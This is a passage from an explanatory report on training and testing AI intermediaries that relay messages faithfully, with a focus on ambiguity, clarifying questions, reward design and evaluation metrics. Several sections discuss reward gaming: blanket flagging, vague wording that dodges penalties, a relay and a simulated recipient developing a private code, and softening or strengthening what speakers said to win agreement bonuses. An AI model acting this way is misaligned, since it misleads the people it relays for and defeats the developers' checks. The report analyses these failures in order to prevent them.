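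The requirement suits documents such as consent forms, which a translator can correct before anyone reads them. Reviewing each spoken sentence this way would hold up the conversation. For spoken conversations, the rule instead requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one for meaningful access to care.

The rule mentions non-literal language, which covers many idioms and hints, but it doesn't single out ambiguity. A reviewer who compares a patient's "My grandmother had breast cancer" with a Mandarin translation can see that the machine used *nainai*, the father's mother, but can't tell whether that was right, because the English doesn't specify the side of the family. Review helps here only if the reviewer can contact the patient or is allowed to replace the word with a note that the side is unknown.

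## Training models to relay faithfully

A developer can instruct an intermediary to ask the supplier what "next Friday" means only when the date matters. But these instructions have to override habits the model learned in training, and most training rewards a finished message.

### Why ordinary training favours silent resolution

Translation models learn from source sentences, each paired with one finished translation. If the source is ambiguous, the translation shows the reading that the translator chose, and seldom includes a note about the other reading or a question to the author. Developers usually judge a system by how closely its output resembles a human translation. Sperber and colleagues describe this as the traditional idea of quality in machine translation, and Fantinuoli calls word-level fidelity scores the dominant target for developers.

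Pilault and colleagues give an example of the effect on ambiguous sentences. They use BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and phrases it shares with a reference translation. The English sentence "The closer you can get to him, the better" could be translated into French with a formal or informal "you", but the reference uses the formal *vous*. A translation that differs only in using the informal form loses 58 points. A system that gave both forms, or asked which to use, would lose points too.

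Chat models also learn from people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Raters usually see only the next message. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this makes raters prefer a complete answer that assumes too much over a question whose value only appears later, but they didn't measure it. *STaR-GATE* (2024) cites a finding by Shaikh and colleagues that RLHF is associated with fewer follow-up questions, which fits the suspicion but doesn't show that raters are the cause.

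More direct evidence suggests that reward models discourage flagging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that human raters were biased against hedged wording. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. These tests used answers to questions rather than relayed messages, but an intermediary trained on such scores would probably learn to leave out flags such as "this could mean 11 or 18 December".

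### Judging a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi judge a model's clarifying question only after the user has replied to it. They take a question with several accepted answers and create one simulated user for each answer. The model proposes clarifying questions, each user replies, and the model then answers each user. The best clarifying question is the one that leads the most users to the answer they wanted. If a direct answer does equally well, they prefer it, which discourages needless questions. They then train the model on pairs of better and worse responses.

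They tested this on 1,960 trivia questions. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system gave with the share of its answers that were right. The models in the last three columns always asked a question first.

| Base model | Direct answer | Trained on example questions | Then on ordinary reward-model scores | Then on future-turn labels instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
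| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

The ordinary reward model, trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, helped little in picking useful questions. Looking one exchange ahead helped all three models.

The method was less successful at teaching a model when to ask. A Llama 2 version that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, while asking equally often at random scored 23.4. Each simulated user also knew the answer it wanted and may have hinted at it. The researchers threw out replies that stated the answer, but Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions still rose from 25.4 to 38.3 when it asked first, although there was nothing to clarify.

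### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They score a conversation $t$ in which the user has a goal $g$ roughly as

$$R^*(t\mid g)=S(t,g)-\min(\lambda N,1)+J(t)$$

where $S$ measures how well the final result meets the goal, $N$ is the length of the conversation in tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. $J$ is another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1. To score a single response, the program simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages $R^*$ over them.

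They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model untrained and with a version prompted to ask questions.

| Task | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained (online DPO version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: share passing the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: share correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

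In a study with 201 people writing documents, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 percent. One person complained that the prompted version "asked me the same questions over and over."

The researchers also compared ways of scoring two responses to a vague coding request. One response made several assumptions and wrote the program, while the other asked what the user wanted. A model judging immediate helpfulness scored the first response higher, but the conversation-level reward was much higher for the second.

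### Separate rewards for when and how to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses separate rewards for the decision to ask and the quality of the question. For the decision, the model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one. It gets zero for answering a clear request directly.

The quality of a question depends on how much the user's reply helps:

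$$G=\log P(y^*\mid h,u)-\log P(y^*\mid h)$$

Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the conversation up to and including the question, and $u$ is the reply. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, $G$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the reply only repeats the original request, $G$ is close to zero.

On questions about financial tables, a prompted Qwen2.5 7B asked for clarification on 33 percent of ambiguous questions and 41 percent of clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random. After training, it asked on 87 percent of ambiguous questions and 26 percent of clear ones, and its answer score rose from 0.481 to 0.795. When trained without the reward for when to ask, it asked on only 17 percent of ambiguous questions. When trained without the reward for quality, it still asked often, but its answers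 after asking were worse.

*SpeakRL* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to reward clarification directly. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* has a model list several interpretations with an answer for each, which resembles flagging the ambiguity.

### What changes with two parties

All these methods were designed for an assistant with one user, who answers the clarifying question, receives the result, and can object if it is wrong. When an intermediary relays a message from a supplier to a buyer, the supplier answers the question but the buyer acts on the message, for example by hiring a crane. Training therefore has to simulate both people and judge success by what the buyer does.

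The intermediary can also keep the speaker's original wording, which an assistant answering a trivia question can't do. Sometimes no single reading is correct, because the speaker hasn't decided or wants to leave the matter open.

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) come closer to relaying in *Stance Drift*. They give a model a position on a debate topic, such as "Agree", and have it write an argument. A second copy, which sees only the topic and the argument, then has to identify the position. They suggest using the share of positions identified correctly as a reward in reinforcement learning, but haven't tried it.

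A training run for an intermediary could work like this:

1. The program gives the simulated supplier a hidden meaning, such as delivery on 18 December, and gives the simulated buyer a reason to care, such as a crane to hire.
2. The supplier writes, "We'll deliver next Friday."
3. The intermediary chooses a reading, flags the doubt, asks the supplier or keeps the wording open.
4. If the intermediary asks, the supplier answers according to the hidden meaning, or sometimes doesn't answer.
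5. The buyer sees only what the intermediary sends, and hires the crane, waits or asks a question.
6. The program compares this action with what the buyer would have done knowing what the supplier meant.

The hidden meaning has to vary between runs of the same message. If "next Friday" always means the 18th in training, the model will learn to write "18 December" without asking. Some speakers should also be undecided. If a seller hasn't decided whether to give a discount and the buyer concludes that the answer was no, the program should count this as a misunderstanding.

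The simulated buyer should stay fixed while the intermediary learns. If they train together, they could develop a private code in which, say, "on Friday" means the earlier date and "Friday" the later one. They would then score perfectly, but the intermediary's messages would confuse real buyers. Li and colleagues found a related reason to keep the scorer fixed. When the model in training also estimated the value of its own questions, its answer score was 0.607 instead of 0.795.

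### A reward for relaying

A simple reward for each run is

$$R=-(L\,M+a\,A+I)$$

$M$ is 1 if the recipient acts differently than they would have if they had known what the speaker meant to convey, and 0 otherwise. $L$ is the loss from that mistake. $A$ is the number of details that the relayed message attributes to the speaker without support from the speaker's messages or answers, and $a$ is the penalty for each. $I$ is the total penalty for interruptions, which is 1 for each flag and 4 for each question under the illustrative values used earlier.

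*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) offers a starting point for measuring $A$. It proposes an intermediary that interviews the sender, and suggests evaluating the intermediary by checking its record for added and omitted concepts. The paper does not use these measures as a reward.

Suppose the supplier means the 18th, a mistake costs 100 and each unsupported detail costs 2.

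| What the intermediary does | When the buyer hires the crane | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Friday 11 December" | The 11th | −102 |
| Writes "Friday 18 December" without asking | The 18th | −2 |
| Flags both dates | The 18th, after checking | −1 |
| Asks, then relays the answer | The 18th | −4 |
| Keeps "next Friday" | The 11th | −100 |

In this run, a lucky guess scores better than asking a question. But if guesses are right nine times in ten, the average penalty over many runs is 12 for guessing, compared with the 5 calculated earlier for asking. The program therefore has to compare these averages, or it will train the model to guess when it should ask.

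The charge $a$ also changes which option is best. If only printer paper is at stake and a mistake carries a penalty of 10, silently choosing the likelier date has an expected penalty of 1 without the charge and 3 with it. Flagging has an expected penalty of 1.5, so the charge makes it the better choice. A developer who sets $a$ too high will get an intermediary that flags unimportant details.

This full setup is untested, although researchers have tried some of its parts.

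| Part of the setup | Closest test |
|---|---|
| A speaker with a hidden meaning | Zhang, Knox and Choi and Li and colleagues, training with one user |
| A recipient who sees only the relayed text | Liu and colleagues, without training |
| A charge for interruptions | Wu, Galley and colleagues, for length; Li and colleagues, for needless questions |
| A charge for added content | None of these studies; Rafi and colleagues only propose measures |
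| A choice among all four options | None of these studies |

### Constant questions and blanket hedges

A simulated speaker doesn't tire of questions, so without a penalty for interruptions, the best policy would be to ask about everything, since that leaves the fewest errors. Even with a penalty, a trained model may ask too often. About 16 percent of the questions in Li and colleagues' financial dataset are ambiguous. At the rates they report, the trained model would seek clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous questions in every hundred and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary.

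An intermediary can also protect itself by flagging everything. In the crane example, a flag costs 1 and prevents half the mistakes, so flagging is worthwhile whenever the chance of a costly mistake is above 2 percent. Real buyers would stop reading the warnings, but a simulated buyer who reads the hundredth as carefully as the first would make flagging everything look like a good policy. The simulated buyer should therefore read less carefully as flags become more common, but developers would need data from real users to know how much less.

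Vague wording is harder to catch. The intermediary could write "We'll deliver in mid-December", which adds no false detail and avoids the penalty for flagging an ambiguity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a case in which preference models chose a broad, superficial answer over the specific one that most people preferred. If a developer uses such a model as a judge, it may penalise an honest "I'm not sure which Friday" and accept "mid-December". Penalising omitted details would help, since the supplier did name a Friday. But each new penalty can create another loophole. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias at a time shifts the pressure to other biases.

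### Speakers who are less clear than the simulation

Most simulated users answer fully and correctly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, tested what happens when they don't. In their harshest condition, a program had a 40 percent chance of replacing each sentence of a simulated customer's replies with the word "inaudible." The customer didn't know anything was missing. A small Qwen3.5 model trained with clear customers completed 53.9 percent of retail tasks for clear customers, but 41.2 percent when sentences were replaced this way.

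The obvious remedies failed. Standard reinforcement learning with customers who were unclear gave no reliable improvement. A prompt that made the model ask five times as often after a gap changed success on booking tasks by less than two points. A bonus for repairs didn't help because different attempts usually earned the same bonus.

The timing of the question mattered more. The researchers revisited 150 moments when a conversation seemed to have lost a useful detail. Restoring the customer's full reply raised success by 11 points. A single request to repeat it recovered 41 percent of this gain, and 25 percent in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking after every gap recovered only 12 percent.

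Bao and colleagues made progress by having the model write down, before each step, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was trying to find out. They then trained it by comparing attempts whose notes described the same situation. When customers were unclear, this raised the larger of their two models' success rate on booking tasks from 74.8 percent with standard reinforcement learning to 81.5 percent. An intermediary could keep a similar record, such as "The buyer needs the date to hire a crane, and the supplier's wording allows two dates." Nobody has tested this for relaying, and it may be harder there because an ambiguous phrase like "next Friday" looks complete, unlike a gap marked "inaudible."

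### Pressure to make the parties agree

The reward above deliberately gives no credit for reaching a deal. If a company adds a bonus for agreements or satisfied users, the intermediary can earn it by changing what people say. For example, it could turn "I want this sorted or I'm done" into "I'd appreciate your help with this", and the conversation would probably go more smoothly.

Some evidence suggests this would work. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which AI-suggested replies changed how people wrote and made them trust each other more, possibly because the suggestions were more positive. Models also soften messages without any such bonus. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that when AI systems repeatedly rewrote one another's text, emotions became muted and differences in certainty disappeared.

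Models can also make people sound more forceful than they are. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the most common change for seven of nine models was to turn a moderate position into a strong one. GPT-5.4 preserved a plain "Agree" only 15 percent of the time. Penalising only softening could make this worse, so the program should penalise strengthening too. It should also count walking away as the right outcome when an accurately informed buyer would do so.

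### Training, prompting and written principles

Prompting is much cheaper than training, and a developer can change a prompt in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues found that it can help, but unevenly. GPT-5.4 preserved 59.3 percent of positions with the ordinary prompt. Telling it to check its work from an impartial reviewer's point of view raised this to 63.7 percent, and adding a medium amount of reasoning raised it to 77.5 percent. However, the added reasoning lowered the share of neutral positions it preserved from 72.1 to 60.7 percent. Giving examples made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini.

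Training worked better than prompting in the studies of clarifying questions, but those studies used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A leading model may need less training to ask clarifying questions well. In the customer-service tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra asked fewer questions than GPT-4.1 and gained far more from them.

Written principles are most useful for rules that an intermediary should never break for convenience, such as not inventing an offer. A high reward for successful deals could outweigh a small penalty for added content, but a clear rule makes this less likely. People can also read a rule and object to it, which is difficult with a set of reward weights. During training, a developer could use a judge model to check each relayed message against the rules. The judge would need testing too, since it might be biased against hedging, as the reward models are.

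A sensible approach would be to use principles to set what the intermediary must not change, training to teach it when to interrupt, and prompts to give it the details of a particular job. The studies here don't compare this proposal with the alternatives.

### Calibration and different settings

To handle ambiguity well, an intermediary must know how likely it is to be wrong. Training with ordinary reward models can distort that estimate. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that these models scored the same answer higher when it was stated with more confidence, whether or not it was correct.

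A developer could have the intermediary privately record the probability $p$ of its preferred reading before it acts, and add a penalty of $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the speaker meant that reading and 0 if not. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and records 0.9, the average penalty is 0.090. If it records 0.98, the penalty is 0.096. Honest reporting gets the lowest penalty, but the difference is small, so the model would need many examples to learn to report honestly. This kind of score is standard in forecasting, but the studies covered here haven't used it to train an intermediary.

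How often an intermediary should ask questions also depends on the setting. During training, the program could vary the penalty for asking and state it in the intermediary's instructions, so that one model learns to behave differently in an email exchange and at a conference. A method by Berant and colleagues, which Li and colleagues compare with their own, already lets developers control how often a model asks by setting a penalty. That method was for question answering, and nobody has shown that a relay would adapt as well.

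Settings also differ in what they allow an intermediary to do. Where court interpreters may not question a witness directly, the system should remove that option instead of penalizing its use. Developers should also test the intermediary with the people who will use it. Li and colleagues warn that their reward reflects its annotators' ideas of what is ambiguous, so a model may work less well for people who phrase things differently. An intermediary trained mainly on American messages might question a Scottish supplier's "next Friday" every week, even after the supplier and buyer have come to use it the same way.

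## Testing whether a model relays faithfully

To test an intermediary, a developer needs messages for which the right behaviour is known in advance. In machine translation, the usual test compares a system's output with a reference translation that a person wrote beforehand. BLEU, the word-matching score from the previous section, works this way. Newer metrics such as COMET use a neural network trained on human ratings, so they can recognise a paraphrase.

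### Why a reference penalises doubt

Suppose a Spanish supplier writes *Entregaremos el próximo viernes* ("We will deliver next Friday"), meaning the 11th, and the reference translation is "We will deliver on Friday 11 December." BLEU combines the shares of an output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also appear in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The table gives the single-word and pair shares for four possible outputs.

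| Output | Words found in the reference | Word pairs found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "We will deliver on Friday 18 December." (wrong date) | 6 of 7 | 4 of 6 |
| "We will deliver next Friday." (open wording) | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| "We will deliver next Friday. This could mean 11 or 18 December." (flag) | 6 of 12 | 2 of 11 |
| "Which Friday do you mean?" (question) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

The relay with the wrong date matches the reference best. If the reference kept "next Friday", a relay that left the wording open would score higher, but one that flagged the ambiguity would still lose points for its extra words, and one that asked a question would still match almost nothing.

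Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that a faithful translation should keep an ambiguity when the target language allows it naturally. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could be either man's. If the reference translation makes it Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity may lose points even though it is more faithful to the source.

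COMET takes the original as input as well as the reference, so in principle it could detect this. To test how much it uses each, Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated sentence. COMET's average score fell from 0.88 to 0.84 when the original was replaced, and to 0.45 when the reference was replaced. Two newer metrics were more balanced. Replacing the reference worsened XCOMET-XXL's scores 1.5 times as much as replacing the original, and MetricX-24's scores 1.3 times as much.

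References are still useful for measuring general quality. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) tested translations of speech full of hesitations and false starts, and found that the metrics that used a reference agreed best with human ratings. But a metric can match human ratings on most sentences and still be wrong on the few that have two meanings.

Human scoring can have the same problem. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, studied eight language models' entries in an annual translation competition. Some models commented or offered several translations, mainly when a short text lacked context. An intermediary may have good reason to do this in such cases. An automatic metric put Gemini 1.5 Pro in the top group for two of eight languages. When the researchers dropped every passage where any model had commented, offered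 alternatives or refused to translate, Gemini was in the top group for six. Its error score from human raters in German also improved, from 2.20 to 1.36. Some of this change came from dropping refusals, which few users would want.

Briakou and colleagues found that telling a model to "output the translation and nothing else" works quite well. This makes scores easier to compare, but it forbids the model from flagging ambiguity. They also suggest putting comments and alternatives in their own output field. That would suit an intermediary better, because a developer could score the translation and the note separately.

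### Accurate sentences in a failed conversation

Fantinuoli argues that machine interpreting suffers from an "accuracy illusion", in which systems score well on individual sentences but fail to support a conversation. In his example of a business meeting, the system gets every name and figure right. But it runs two turns behind, doesn't make clear what "this proposal" refers to, and drops the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final. The participants interrupt and backtrack, and eventually switch to English.

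The meeting is an illustration. Fantinuoli cites reports that users find live machine interpreting far worse than professional interpreting, but doesn't present an experiment that measured both accuracy and success in the same conversations.

A metric that scores one sentence at a time can't detect when a name is translated inconsistently across a conversation, since each version may be a fair translation. *Effects of Machine Translation on Collaborative Work* (2006), by Naomi Yamashita and Toru Ishida, describes an experiment where this inconsistency occurred. Eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan matched figures over a chat system, partly in English and partly in their own languages through machine translation. The system translated their short names for the figures inconsistently, so when one person repeated a partner's name for a figure, the partner could receive a different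 name. Machine translation was much worse in 2006 than it is today, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is now.

Scores can also be too low. Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026), in *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, point out that good interpreters summarise, reorder and leave things out, which reduces the overlap with a reference. They also mention studies in which translation metrics tracked human ratings of interpreting, although one of these used a single interpreter's work. The metrics therefore measure some real qualities of the text, but they provide little evidence of whether two people understood each other.

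### The same sentence in two contexts

A better test changes the context so that the right translation changes too. DiscEvalMT, a test set that Rachel Bawden and colleagues published in 2018, includes the sentence "It's a little steeper than I was expecting." The French should use *cher* (expensive) when the previous sentence is "So what do you say to £50?" and *raide* (steep) when it is "How are your feet holding up?" A model that ignores the context gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time, however good its French is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports results on this test set.

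Both contexts in such a pair settle the meaning, so the test rewards a model for choosing correctly but never for declining to choose. A test for an intermediary also needs a version in which the context leaves the meaning open. For example, "We'll deliver next Friday" could mean the 11th or the 18th. "The goods leave the factory on the 15th" points to the 18th, while "Our warehouse closes on the 12th" points to the 11th. The model should relay the right date when it has either of these sentences. When it has no other information, it should flag the ambiguity, ask which date is meant, or keep the original wording.

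*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* comes close to this design. It pairs ambiguous sentences with unambiguous versions and tests whether a model's translations vary more in meaning for the ambiguous ones. Greater variation can show that a model is unsure, but not that it would tell the recipient about the ambiguity.

The developer also has to check that the scoring method can use the context. Zaranis and colleagues tested their eleven metrics when the previous sentence made a person's gender clear. The best metric still scored the version with the wrong gender at least as high as the correct one 14 percent of the time. For GPT-4o, the figure was 44 percent.

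### Test sets of ambiguous sentences

*VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026) presents a test set of 2,500 English captions for a model to translate into Chinese. Each contains an expression that only the accompanying picture makes clear. Captions were included only if two language models both classified them as ambiguous without the picture, and two native speakers of Chinese checked the translations. Another model judges whether a translation expresses the correct meaning. On a sample of 500, its verdicts agreed closely with human ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

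Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the untuned models, resolved every marked ambiguity in 46 percent of the test captions. The figure was still 38 percent without the pictures and 36 percent with random pictures. Since the captions are supposed to be ambiguous without their pictures, many of these correct answers were probably plausible guesses, which VIDA scores the same as any other correct answer.

The judge accepts only one meaning as correct, so it marks a translation wrong if it leaves the meaning open. In one caption, a woman is holding an "object", and the picture shows that it is a paddle. A model that uses the general Chinese word for "object" fails, even though it has relayed exactly what the caption said. This scoring makes sense for testing whether models use pictures, but an intermediary trained to do well on the test would learn to be more specific than the speaker.

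Developers could still reuse the material by running each caption with and without its picture. With the picture, the model would have to choose the right meaning. Without it, the model would have to flag the ambiguity, ask about it, or keep the translation general. A model that translated confidently both times would fail the case without the picture.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna et al., 2026) uses rules written for each example instead of a single correct meaning. It has 3,456 examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules each. One example is a Latin prophecy to a soldier, *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*. Depending on where the reader pauses, it means that he will return and never die in the war, or that he will never return and will die in it. The rule requires the translation to leave both outcomes possible. Most models' German versions put a comma before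 "never", which fixes the meaning as "he will return". The human translator left out the commas.

A rule can describe any behaviour, so this format suits relaying well. For the supplier's message, the rule might be: "The output must not give a single date. It may keep 'next Friday', give both dates or ask which one the supplier means." But someone has to write a rule for every message, and the rules cover only what their writers thought of.

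The benchmark's overall scores are a weak measure of how well models handle ambiguity, because most of its examples test other things, such as idioms and cultural knowledge. The scores are also low by design, because contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten models failed it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 40 percent.

### Asking questions about both versions

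A developer can also ask the same questions about the original and the relayed message. If the answers differ, the relay changed something. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes the program used to make the question tables that helped people judge translations in the earlier experiment. One model lists the facts in an English sentence, and another uses them to write roughly three questions. The program then answers the questions from both the original and the back-translation, and scores how many words the answers share.

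The program's accept-or-reject decisions matched those based on professional translators' error ratings 76 percent of the time. A simpler method that only measured how similar the back-translation was to the original matched them 69 percent of the time. The average score differed little between translations with no real errors (0.74) and those with critical ones (0.69), so a score is weak evidence about any one message.

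AskQE has trouble detecting changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", and added details that the context implies. Intermediaries commonly overstep in these ways. For example, AskQE may well miss a "No" that the relay added before "I have to work." Ki and colleagues also tested it only on translations out of English.

AskQE has two further weaknesses with ambiguous messages. Back-translation usually turns *nainai* back into plain "grandmother", so the answers match. The questions are also based on facts in the original, so they are unlikely to cover something the original left open.

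Both problems are fairly simple to fix. The questions should ask about details that the target language or the company's form might force the intermediary to supply, and the test should accept "the message doesn't say" as an answer. A model should also answer the questions directly from the Mandarin. If asked which side of the family the grandmother is on, it would answer "not stated" for the English and "the father's" for the Mandarin, and the difference would expose the added detail.

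A model answering the questions may also rely on general knowledge instead of the message. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), which develops a multiple-choice version for sign language translation, deals with this by asking each question without any passage and dropping any the model still gets right.

This doesn't stop a model from correcting a mistranslation as it reads. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a school maths problem in which the German translator had turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday". The problem no longer made sense, but most models worked out what it meant and solved it. If a model does this in a comprehension test, the test will miss the relay's mistake, even though a buyer reading about a delivery might not be able to correct it.

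### Two people with a job to do

The most direct test is to give two people a task they can complete only through the intermediary. Fantinuoli recommends this kind of test but warns that it is costly and hard to standardise.

For example, one participant plays a supplier who knows the goods will arrive on 18 December but has to tell the buyer "next Friday". The other plays a buyer who must hire a crane for the day they arrive. Some pairs use the AI, some use a human interpreter, and some speak the same language and talk directly. The last group shows how often the task goes wrong without an intermediary.

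At the end, each person should privately write down what they think they agreed to, since a friendly closing message doesn't show that they have the same date in mind. The researchers should also record how long the task took and how often someone had to ask again, because an intermediary that gets every pair to the right date is not much use if it takes ten questions each time.

The main weakness of these tests is that people are good at correcting misunderstandings, so a pair can succeed despite a bad relay. For example, if the buyer happens to mention the crane, the supplier may correct the date. Researchers therefore need to check the messages as well as the outcome. Small studies can also miss rare failures. If a system leaves 5 percent of pairs with different dates, a study of 20 pairs has a 36 percent chance of finding no failures.

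### Scoring two systems

Suppose a developer tests two systems on 100 messages, 70 clear and 30 ambiguous. A silent error is a message that gives the recipient a meaning the speaker didn't intend, with no sign of doubt. System A never asks a question and makes 6 silent errors. System B asks about 25 of the ambiguous messages and 7 of the clear ones, and makes 1 silent error.

With the earlier cost of 4 per question, the totals are:

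| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0 | 32 |
| Silent errors | 6 | 1 |
| Total cost at 100 per error | 6 × 100 = 600 | 32 × 4 + 100 = 228 |
| Total cost at 10 per error | 6 × 10 = 60 | 32 × 4 + 10 = 138 |

B is much better when the penalty for an error is 100, and A is better when it is 10. If $L$ is the penalty, they are equal when $6L=128+L$, or $L=25.6$. A ranking that doesn't state the penalty is therefore incomplete. Plain accuracy would favour B by 99 percent to 94 whatever the penalty, and would leave out the 32 interruptions.

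The result also depends on how many messages are ambiguous, and in real correspondence the share may be far below 30 percent. Suppose only 30 of 1,000 messages are ambiguous, each system treats each kind of message as before, and all the errors come from ambiguous messages. A still makes 6 errors. B still asks 25 useful questions, but it now also asks about 97 of the 970 clear messages. With a penalty of 100 per error, A's total is 600 and B's is 588, so B's large lead almost disappears.

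Six errors against one is also a small difference. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large among 30 ambiguous messages would appear by chance about one time in ten. The developer should test both systems on a larger number of ambiguous messages before choosing.

### What to report

A single total leaves out most of what a buyer of such a system needs to know. A useful report would list these counts separately, so that readers can weight each one by how much it matters to them.

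| Measure | What to count | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | Wrong readings relayed without any sign of doubt | A: 6, B: 1 |
| Needless questions | Questions about messages that were clear, or whose readings would lead to the same action | B: at least 7 of 32 |
| Useful flags | Flags that include the intended reading and matter to the recipient, as a share of all flags | Neither system flags |
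| Added commitments | Promises, dates, refusals or demands that the speaker didn't make | Not recorded |
| Lost commitments | Those the speaker made but the recipient didn't get | Not recorded |

The report should count added commitments even when they turn out to be right. If A guessed 24 ambiguous dates correctly, the recipients got the right information, but A still attributed to the speakers 24 dates they hadn't specified. Lost commitments should have their own row because vague wording can drop a promise without adding anything false.

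Testers should also break down the results by language, after checking the test itself. When Peter and colleagues gave GPT-5 a popular set of translated maths problems, it appeared to be 17.6 points worse in French than in English. Much of the gap came from software that misread French number formats, and most of the rest came from faulty questions. After corrections, the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250.

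Breaking down the results by party shows whom the errors help. Of six silent errors, three might cost the customer money and three the company, or all six might cost the customer. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, all six would favour the same side only about 3 percent of the time, so a one-sided result would deserve investigation even in a small test.

An improvement in the average can also hide a growing gap between groups. Zaranis and colleagues found that translating the context sentence cut one metric's error rate from 28 to 19 percent. But the metric went from making slightly fewer errors about women than about men to making almost seven times as many.

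### When annotators disagree about the meaning

All these counts depend on knowing what the speaker meant. In VIDA, the two annotators discussed their disagreements and referred any that remained to a third person. Korybski and colleagues' two evaluators found largely the same interpreting errors, and settled the rest in a meeting with an experienced conference interpreter. These methods work when everyone can examine the evidence, such as a picture or a transcript. But if annotators disagree about which day a speaker meant by "next Friday", they may agree on an answer in a meeting without any of them knowing whether it is right.

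The speaker is the best source for what a message meant. In an experiment, researchers can assign the meaning in advance. In a trial with real users, right after the supplier sends the message, researchers can ask which date the supplier meant. Asking beforehand might lead the supplier to write more clearly than usual, and asking after a dispute has begun gives them a reason to choose the convenient answer. The supplier should also be able to answer "I hadn't decided."

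The sender of an archived message may not be available to explain it. The developer can instead have several people separately list every reading they find plausible and choose the likeliest. If seven of ten choose the 18th and three choose the 11th, recording the message as ambiguous is more accurate than taking a majority vote, which would make the 18th correct and treat a flag as unnecessary. The developer can then accept a flag with both dates, a question, or wording that leaves the date open. If a system silently relays one date, the developer can count it as a silent error weighted by the share of people who chose the other: 0.3 for the 18th and 0.7 for the 11th.

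This assumes that the annotators read messages as the real parties would. Ten Americans may all misread a date written by a Scottish supplier, so some annotators should share each party's background. Annotators may also disagree because some of them made a mistake or overlooked a meaning, not because the message is ambiguous. To help tell these cases apart, the developer can show annotators the other readings and ask whether they are possible. The developer should collect first impressions beforehand, since a reading can seem more natural once someone has pointed it out.

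### Language models as judges

Checking thousands of relayed messages by hand is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. According to Zouhar and colleagues, whatever caused a relay to fail may also cause the judge to miss the failure. For example, a judge that always reads "next Friday" as the 11th will approve a relay that made the same assumption.

Six language models scored translations of the benchmark's difficult examples without seeing the rules, and all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones. Bilingual people who rated a sample scored the human translations higher, 81 to 77, and the gap widened to 91 to 68 after they read the rules.

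The rules also helped the models judge translations. When the models only had to check whether a translation followed each rule, their ranking of the systems had a rank correlation of 0.91 with people's, compared with 0.35 for the usual kind of judging. They also favoured their own work less. Without the rules, Gemma 4 placed its own translations higher than other judges did by 28 percent of the length of the ranking. With the rules, this gap fell to 9 percent.

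A model can't reliably write those rules itself. Language models passed 7 percent of the examples on average when they translated without rules, 13 percent when they wrote their own rules first, and 90 percent when they were given the rules written by people. They could often avoid a mistake once someone had pointed it out, but they rarely identified the problem unaided. People should therefore decide what is ambiguous in each test message, and a model can then check large numbers of outputs against their decisions.

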